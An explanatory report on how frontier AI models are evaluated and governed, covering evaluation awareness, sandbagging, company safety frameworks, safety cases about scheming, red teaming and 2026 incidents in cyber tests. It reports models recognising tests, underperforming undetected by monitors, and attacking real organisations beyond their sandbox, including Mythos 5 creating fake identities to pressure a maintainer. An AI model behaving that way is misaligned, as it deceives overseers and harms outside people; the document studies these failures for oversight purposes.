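Unlike a cipher, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that internal signals in all of them differed between test prompts and prompts typical of real use. A simple classifier trained on those signals scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

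Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it has detected a simulation in which nothing has real consequences. Anthropic found signs of both in transcripts from Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In a simulated conversation with a lonely user, the model behaved well, but its internal activity suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned grading. In other cases it appeared to recognise a fake scenario meant to test whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. These examples come mostly from an early version and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

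So far there is more evidence that models recognise tests than that recognising them changes the results. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

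If recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, more trials may not help. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of recognising a set of requests as a test, and then behaves well throughout. It will produce a clean result at least half the time, however many requests there are, so the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.5. The arithmetic counts 520 clean answers as 520 separate pieces of evidence, but they may all result from the model recognising the test once.

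Anthropic looked for one version of this problem, called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills. It sampled 500 transcripts from its biology tests and 300 from its cybersecurity tests, and a grading model found no significant sign of sandbagging in any of them. By the rule of three, the sandbagging rate could still be as high as 0.6% in the biology tests and 1% in the cybersecurity tests, at 95% confidence. Those limits cover only sandbagging that the grader would notice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it.

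### Tests that need few trials

The best defence of dangerous-capability testing is that evaluators can do much better than send a fixed list of requests. Kaur generalises the likelihood ratio by replacing the two failure rates with the chances that a whole testing procedure finds harm in a risky model and in an acceptable one. Suppose a skilled team's campaign would find harm in 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Matching that with a fixed list would take about 4,400 requests if the risky model failed 1 time in 1,000 and the acceptable one 1 time in 2,000. A second clean campaign, by a different team starting afresh, would lower the ratio to about 0.01.

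The 10% rate of finding harm in acceptable models matters as much as the 90% rate in risky ones. If the campaign instead found harm in 85% of acceptable models, a clean result would be about two-thirds as likely from a risky model as from an acceptable one (a ratio of 0.67), and five clean results would be weaker evidence than one from the original campaign. A team that can make almost any model misbehave may be excellent at finding flaws, but its failure to find one is weak evidence about whether the model is in the risky group.

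Kaur chose these percentages to illustrate the calculation, and real ones are scarce. To estimate the first, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous skill. They can then count how often their procedure finds the skill. Particle physicists estimate efficiency for the same purpose. Kaur says AI companies often build suitable models but almost never publish the detection rate. If the positive control doesn't recognise that it is being tested, its detection rate will overstate how well the procedure works on a model that does. The second percentage is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

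The agency could still ask its safety team how often the same tests detected a model known to have the skills in question. If they did so nine times in ten, the clean report would be some evidence that the tested model lacked those skills, even if the team had run only a few tests. If the team had never tried the tests on a model known to have them, the agency would have no good way to tell whether the tested model was harmless or the tests were weak.

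## Lab safety frameworks: written arguments and expert judgment

A capability test produces scores and transcripts, and someone must then decide what to do about them. To guide that decision, many AI companies have published a lab safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one. No test can show directly that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so the decision depends on a written argument and on the people who judge it.

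### From test results to a decision

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all begin with capability thresholds, which describe the abilities a model would need before it could add substantially to the risk of very large harm.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. One covers models that would give people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before the first outside release of a new model, staff run early-warning tests with an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the critical level. If the model crosses the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level. If it has reached that level, the company adds safeguards, estimates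 the remaining risk and writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for the planned use. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A model that reaches no threshold needs no such argument, because Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable. The decision then depends on a null result and how experts interpret it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". For a model past a threshold, the company may consider whether a competitor's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, in which case another release would add little risk. It may also consider how widely it will release the model. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google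 restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties, it said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. That leaves the company free to decide case by case what is sufficient.

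OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026, while testing a model called Astra. A model meets the threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI tightened its security controls, started monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

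OpenAI acted because it could not show that the ability was absent, which puts the burden of proof on the company, as Navaie wants. This is nearly the opposite of the rule in a cybersecurity assessment, where the person who alleges a flaw has to demonstrate it. But OpenAI has not said how unlikely the ability must be to count as ruled out, so an outsider can't tell whether the company would apply the same standard to its next model.

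### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and the company committed to pausing if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were in place. Readers could in principle check whether Anthropic had kept this commitment.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the thresholds in its safety framework. It also dropped a rule about keeping a sixfold safety buffer, because evaluation science was too immature to support a precise number. By February 2026 the company was struggling to rule out that its models could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. When it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus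 4.6, it wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Version 3.0 followed two weeks later, and the current version, 3.4, dates from July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer triggers a fixed list of future safeguards or an implied promise to stop. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. It doesn't promise to meet that standard itself regardless of what its competitors do.

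The main new commitment in Anthropic's framework is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers how Anthropic thinks its models could cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

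Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. Removing those consequences may make the company more honest about its findings, but it also means the findings have less effect on what the company has to do.

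Later versions of Anthropic's policy show how hard it is to turn a worry about AI into something a company can measure. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant progress in capabilities. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power in a normal year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

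In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress from slowing, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI researchers using AI keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's choice is defensible, but it means that a company could depend on AI for much of its research and still be below the threshold.

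Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They worried that dropping the pause commitment would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside review is compulsory only if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out information essential for judging the risk. In April the company also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review.

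They became more positive after studying the details. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, so the promise to pause had always been conditional. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow. They also value the Risk Reports for covering powerful models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released.

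The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He expects that if any leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. He accepts that companies will sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a model is awaiting a decision. A threshold that the company can redefine still gives people terms for discussing the risk, but it is a poor constraint on the company.

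### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. It is more useful to a critic than a list of test results because the critic can point to the exact step that fails.

Suppose the developer of the agency's assistant has fixed the CV trick and now claims that no applicant can use the assistant to read other people's records. The argument is that the assistant can reveal only records it can open, and it can't open any while reading a CV. The evidence is the permission settings and a failed attempt to repeat the attack. One possible defeater is that the assistant keeps notes of its conversations with caseworkers and could reveal a record from them without opening it. The settings would still be correct and the attack would still have failed, but neither would now support the claim. The developer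 would have to show that the assistant keeps no notes, or make a narrower claim.

### Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. It concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company. Showing that a model has good goals is very hard, so Google DeepMind argued that this one could not do severe harm even if its goals were bad. The argument has two premises:

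- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, the ability to find and use facts about its own circumstances.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so a critic has to attack a premise.

The word "both" makes the second premise easier to defend, because the premise is true if the model lacks even one of the two abilities. Suppose the tests justify 90% confidence that the model lacks the stealth and 90% confidence that it lacks the awareness. If the two conclusions could be wrong only for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the premise is 99% likely to be true. If one cause could make both wrong, such as the model deliberately doing badly on tests, the premise's likelihood could be as low as 90%.

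*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside team's review of the case. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the team. The reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counteract the tendency of people who write a safety case to look for support for it.

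Barrett and colleagues found that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth at a top human level on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the more important claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. They reasoned in terms of likelihood ratios but published no numbers, because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective. They noted that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could.

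### Two accidents that needed no stealth

Better tests could strengthen the second premise but not the first. Google DeepMind defended the first by analogy with human employees. It argued that oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. Barrett and colleagues found no case studies or formal analysis supporting this argument and looked for counterexamples.

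In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Both accidents happened without anyone needing to hide anything, because people had access to a system where one bad change could spread quickly and ordinary checks failed.

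These examples are less decisive than they look. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold. Both events were also accidents, whereas the safety case was mainly about deliberate harm. Someone who wanted to cause an outage as large as CrowdStrike's would have had to get a destructive update past colleagues.

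But getting past a routine check takes much less stealth than the first premise requires. Google DeepMind could claim only that severe harm takes some stealth, but its tests would then have to show that the model lacked even that. Its 2026 framework uses a lower bar of this kind. The company now tracks a model if its situational awareness and its stealth in getting around "basic oversight mechanisms" are good enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

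The lack of a definition of severe harm caused problems throughout the review. In an earlier paper, Google DeepMind had said that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that, until society decides, the company must at least state what scale of harm its argument covers. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A model that can push changes to billions of phones needs a very different argument from one that can edit research code, even if their test scores are identical.

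The case was also short-lived, because it relied on the model lacking abilities, many of which useful AI products need. For example, a model that understands its circumstances is a better assistant. Google DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors released within about four months, while its engineers were working to make those successors more capable.

Barrett and colleagues judged Google's safety case by the standard they would expect for a decision to deploy a system that could do great harm. They could not tell whether Google had used it for such a decision or had published it as research. By the standards of research, it did well. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses. That openness made the review possible, because critics cannot test a safety case's premises if the company publishes only its conclusion.

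A single counterexample to a premise breaks the safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous, because the conclusion could still be true. Like security assessors, the reviewers needed only one success, but a working exploit proves that the system itself has a flaw.

### METR's reviews of two Anthropic arguments

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments, and in both cases it agreed with the conclusion more readily than with the evidence.

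The first review, in March 2026, covered Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work inside the company in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. METR read an unredacted version and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It thought that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. METR thought the model may have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It inferred that they might have missed other behaviour of the same kind.

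In May METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. This time METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Much of the problem was a survey about how the model was used. METR thought the survey results were nearly uninformative about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions coarse and the framing poor. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that matters more when a safety conclusion depends on a few people than it would in a large survey.

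METR also found a gap in the argument itself, which better survey questions would not fix. Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, but AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced the researchers, and that speedup could also be dangerous.

Anthropic prepared changes to the section, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. METR still advises readers to start with its original review, where it assessed the argument as Anthropic first made it. Similarly, METR reviewed both the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report and a revised version from March. In both cases, outside review led to a second version of the argument, but only after the model was in use.

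That timing also helps explain why METR accepted conclusions even though it criticised the support for them. By March, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that record. By May, METR also had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. From the February report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

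This evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and it will never exist in the same form for a model the company uses only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August Risk Report, reports on one such model. Outsiders will have to judge Model 2 mostly by what Anthropic writes about it.

### An argument in eight claims

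In the August report, Anthropic set out its case on misalignment as a chain of numbered claims, which makes it easier to criticise than a general discussion would be. According to Mowshowitz, the company divides the risk into harm from misalignment it knows about, from unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and from unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is a product:

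risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as a way to keep track of its terms but doubts that anyone can measure them. Anthropic describes them in words such as "unlikely" and "low", and gives the final rating in words too. It raised that rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so it is hard to say what evidence would have required a different rating.

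Writing the argument as claims does show which of them matter most. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as reasoning that leaves no trace in the text they write while working. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Its evidence for the claim comes from tests in which models did badly at tasks that require these abilities, but a model with strong covert abilities might be able to do badly on purpose.

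The report also includes a measurement that is more informative than a small survey. Anthropic tested how often a model could find the root cause of problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those that an earlier model solved reliably. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, and Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its researchers would reach about 85%. The 85% figure is a judgement, but readers can track the measured success rate from report to report to see how quickly the gap is closing.

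### The finding on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's framework has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for help with new ones. The company treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed only the lower threshold.

Outside researchers who assessed the public evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the higher threshold, but they were uneasy about how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Anthropic based most of its case on experts who worked with the model and judged whether it had good ideas, sound strategic sense and a realistic view of its own advice. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Experts can notice things that automatic tests don't measure, but readers cannot reproduce their judgements. With only three people, the result could also depend heavily on whom Anthropic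 asked.

The reviewers also suspected that the RNA design task, an automated test, had not shown the model's best performance. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They could not be certain, so they asked Anthropic to increase the model's computing budget, publish how its score changes with a larger budget, or justify the current limit.

They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks before release, although it had given third parties early access to study other dangers, including a model acting on its own. Their agreement is weaker support than METR's because they saw only what Anthropic had published.

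Anthropic thinks that a developer whose model crosses the higher threshold would probably need security at about RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop theft by the most capable states. It recommends that level to the industry but has not committed to reaching it alone. If the experts had judged Mythos 5.1 slightly more capable, Anthropic would have had a model that needed stronger security than it had promised to provide.

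### Security as part of the safety argument

In these frameworks, cybersecurity matters mainly because the safety argument depends on it. A company may train a model to refuse questions about weapons and add filters that block dangerous answers, but someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can undo that training and run the model without the filters. Anthropic's standard for a strong argument therefore covers both misuse through its products and theft of the weights. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its critical thresholds, from a strengthened version of RAND's Level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks to Level 4 for fully automated AI research.

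An exploit found by a security assessor can become a defeater in a safety case. If testers find a reliable way around the filters, the safety case no longer supports the claim that users can't get help with a weapon, even though the capability test results have not changed.

Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web considers this the most serious disclosure in the report (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The disclosure doesn't show that any contractor misused a model, but an argument that relied on the filters was wrong about those 133 million conversations. Testing how well the filters worked would not have revealed the problem. Someone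 had to check whether they were switched on, and control checklists are good for that kind of check.

The companies also differ on whether to count help with cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for it. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from version 3.0 of its framework without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer think cyber operations are likely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, particularly since cybersecurity incidents were the reason for the higher misalignment rating.

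None of the three frameworks covers an ordinary vulnerability unless it could contribute to harm on a very large scale. The CV trick in the agency's assistant could expose every applicant's records even if the developer of the underlying model fully complied with its framework.

### Why discrimination is mostly absent

These frameworks do not cover the agency's impact ratio of 0.70 either. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind similarly limit their frameworks to severe harm. Nvidia and Cohere, both on METR's list, reportedly do address discrimination in their frameworks.

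There are good reasons for a narrow scope. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophe, and a document that covered every possible harm would probably be vaguer about all of them. The methods also suit different problems. A company can test before release whether a model can explain how to grow a virus, but the agency's ratio depended on who applied, which course they chose and how caseworkers used the recommendations, none of which the model's developer would have known. Unequal treatment can do lasting damage, but an auditor can usually measure it while the system is in use, and the agency can then change the system. Safeguards against a pandemic have to be assessed before one happens.

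The first objection is to how the companies measure severity. A definition based on single incidents, like the one Barrett and colleagues borrowed from government sources, leaves out harm that builds up through many small decisions. If thousands of employers used the same model to screen applicants, it could shut a group out of a large part of the job market without any one rejection looking severe. The developer would be better placed than any single employer to notice the pattern.

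The companies' choices also depend on more than the nature of the risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm, a reason that Mowshowitz calls "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Google DeepMind has a critical threshold for harmful manipulation, which it describes as exploratory. OpenAI later included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document on its legal duties, which also has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Legal requirements seem able to widen what a company assesses, although this framework has no risk tiers for discrimination.

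A narrow framework does little harm if readers know it is narrow and the company makes equally firm commitments about discrimination elsewhere. Anthropic's policy assigns catastrophic risk to a named officer and provides for regular public reports and a route to the board. A usage policy mainly tells customers what they may not do, which is a much weaker commitment than a duty to measure unequal outcomes and publish the results.

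## Red teaming and incidents: one event read as three kinds of evidence

Company safety reports often describe their tests as red teaming, which broadly means having people or programs try to make a system fail. Security assessors and some researchers who study bias also use the term, but the three groups do quite different work. A buyer who learns that a red team has tested a model still doesn't know what the team was looking for.

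Evidence from a failed test can be just as hard to interpret. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI models attacked real companies and people unconnected to the tests. Investigators had to work out how much of the fault lay in the test environments and how much in the models.

### From mock enemies to chatbot prompts

In American military simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the enemy and the blue team played the home side. Security professionals adopted the terms, according to CSET, for exercises in which a red team tries to break into a building or network as a real attacker would and a blue team defends it. Khlaaf and Myers West write in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the purpose is to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. An organisation can therefore do well even if the red team gets in, as long as its staff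 notice quickly and limit the damage.

In AI, red teaming usually means writing prompts to get a model to produce something its developer doesn't want. Often there is no break-in and no blue team of defenders. CSET compares this to stress testing, in which engineers try unusual inputs to see what software does. A team that only writes prompts will miss other attacks, such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data. Some companies, including Google and Nvidia, cover such attacks in their red teaming.

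The best-known public red-teaming exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, with the White House as co-host. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models from several companies. One challenge was to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number, and others concerned bias.

These successes are different kinds of evidence. Obtaining the card number is close to a security assessor's proof of concept, because the model was supposed to keep it secret. Ordinary users could get a wrong answer to a maths problem without trying, so the important measure there is how often it happens.

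A success at eliciting bias is harder to interpret. Suppose a participant gets a chatbot to write that people from a certain country make bad tenants. A security assessor would ask what the participant had gained, since anyone can type that sentence without a chatbot. A fairness auditor would ask whether landlords who use the chatbot reject more applicants from that country, and answering that would take many applications. A catastrophic-risk evaluator would probably set the conversation aside because the harm is too small for a lab safety framework. The participant has shown that the model can produce the sentence, but that does not answer the questions these specialists normally ask.

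CSET thought the event was a good way to teach the public why AI needs testing, but warned regulators not to treat red teaming as a synonym for testing. If a law required red teaming without defining it, a company could comply with whatever version it found easiest. Some organisers acknowledged that their use of the term was ambiguous.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and several colleagues, argues that published rates often do not support claims that one system is safer than another. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the measurements are valid for both systems.

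Suppose any single attack has a 10% chance of working on model A or model B. One team attacks model A once per prompt and reports a success rate of 10%. Another team attacks model B 20 times per prompt and counts the prompt as a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the second team will report about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), although the models are equally easy to attack.

Grading errors can also create a false difference between models. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of prompts for both models, and both teams make one attempt per prompt and use the same program to grade the results. The program counts every real success, but also wrongly counts 2% of model A's harmless answers and 15% of model B's as successes. The reported success rates will be about 12% and 24%, and running more prompts won't reduce the difference.

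### Anthropic's change of mind

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

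The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of data. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had been told they were in a simulation and that it was arguably reasonable for them to believe this.

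In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three in more depth. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

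The operational explanation remained popular outside the company. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces all four incidents to the misconfiguration but also criticises the models' reasoning. Anthropic agrees that a properly isolated test would have prevented the incidents. But many models could run in a badly isolated test without attacking anyone, so the misconfiguration explains how the attacks were possible better than why the models attacked.

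### The incident at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* says security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. Mythos 5 had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and had created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

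AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so a faulty connection could not explain this incident. It had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most a model could do. Some task instructions were wrong and led models to treat the task as having no permitted solution. But in other runs, models went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed.

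Willison (2026), a software commentator, described the event as AISI accidentally attacking other organisations. This description places responsibility on the tester, as the owner of an attacked system probably would. AISI's first remedies were also ordinary security measures: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better checks on the tasks. AISI (2026) later described its alignment work as an additional dimension of the investigation.

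The size of the incident depends on what is counted. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. For the security team, this was one incident. Someone comparing models might instead note that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%).

This comparison has the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Errors in the task instructions may also have affected some models more than others. The difference is a good reason to look more closely at Mythos 5, but it doesn't measure how much more likely Mythos 5 is than GPT-5.6 Sol to do this.

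### What happened when researchers replayed the attacks

If the models attacked only because they mistook real targets for simulated ones, convincing them that the targets were real should have stopped them. Anthropic and AISI each tested this by changing some of the information given to a model and restarting it partway through a recorded run. Another program imitated the outside world, so nobody was at risk.

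Anthropic edited the most recent messages in its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI edited the summary that Mythos 5 had written of its earlier work (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, 2026). They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

| Change to the recorded run | What Mythos 5 did |
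| --- | --- |
| Strong hints that the target was real (Anthropic) | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| One line stating that the host was on the public internet (Anthropic) | Never went ahead by the same route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| A reminder of the task's limits just before the next action (Anthropic) | Stopped in 90% of replays |
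| The same reminder three turns earlier (Anthropic) | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| All 16 additions to the summary (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Attacked in every replay |
| The same additions and a section headed "do not attack" (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Attacked in 3 of 25 replays |

The first row is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's original interpretation. The hints changed what the model wrote about its target but had little effect on its actions. The second row still supports part of that interpretation, because a blunt enough statement did stop the original attack.

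Surprisingly, one line worked in Anthropic's test when 16 additions failed in AISI's. The tests used different incidents, but the placement of the text may also explain the difference. The warning in the reminders was much more effective when it was the last thing the model had read than it was a few steps later, and AISI's additions were inside a long summary. If so, a company can't rely on a rule in the opening instructions to restrain a model that works for 30 hours.

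The result of 3 in 25 is alarming, but with so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how the model justified its conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes would probably have gone in both directions.

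Anthropic found a similar pattern when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. This gap exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies were asked directly and the original model often didn't mention whether the evidence was real. Still, in 72% of cases the original model explicitly treated the evidence as part of the simulation.

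One of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped by itself when it identified its target as real, and in July Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models behave better. When researchers replayed that run, the model carried on attacking in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

### Asking a model and watching it

Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and six of them frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

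Even so, the gap is a problem for any safety test that consists of questions. A questionnaire about ethics measures a model's answers about a situation, and these models could describe the harm correctly and then cause it. This is a failure of construct validity, which adding more questions would not fix.

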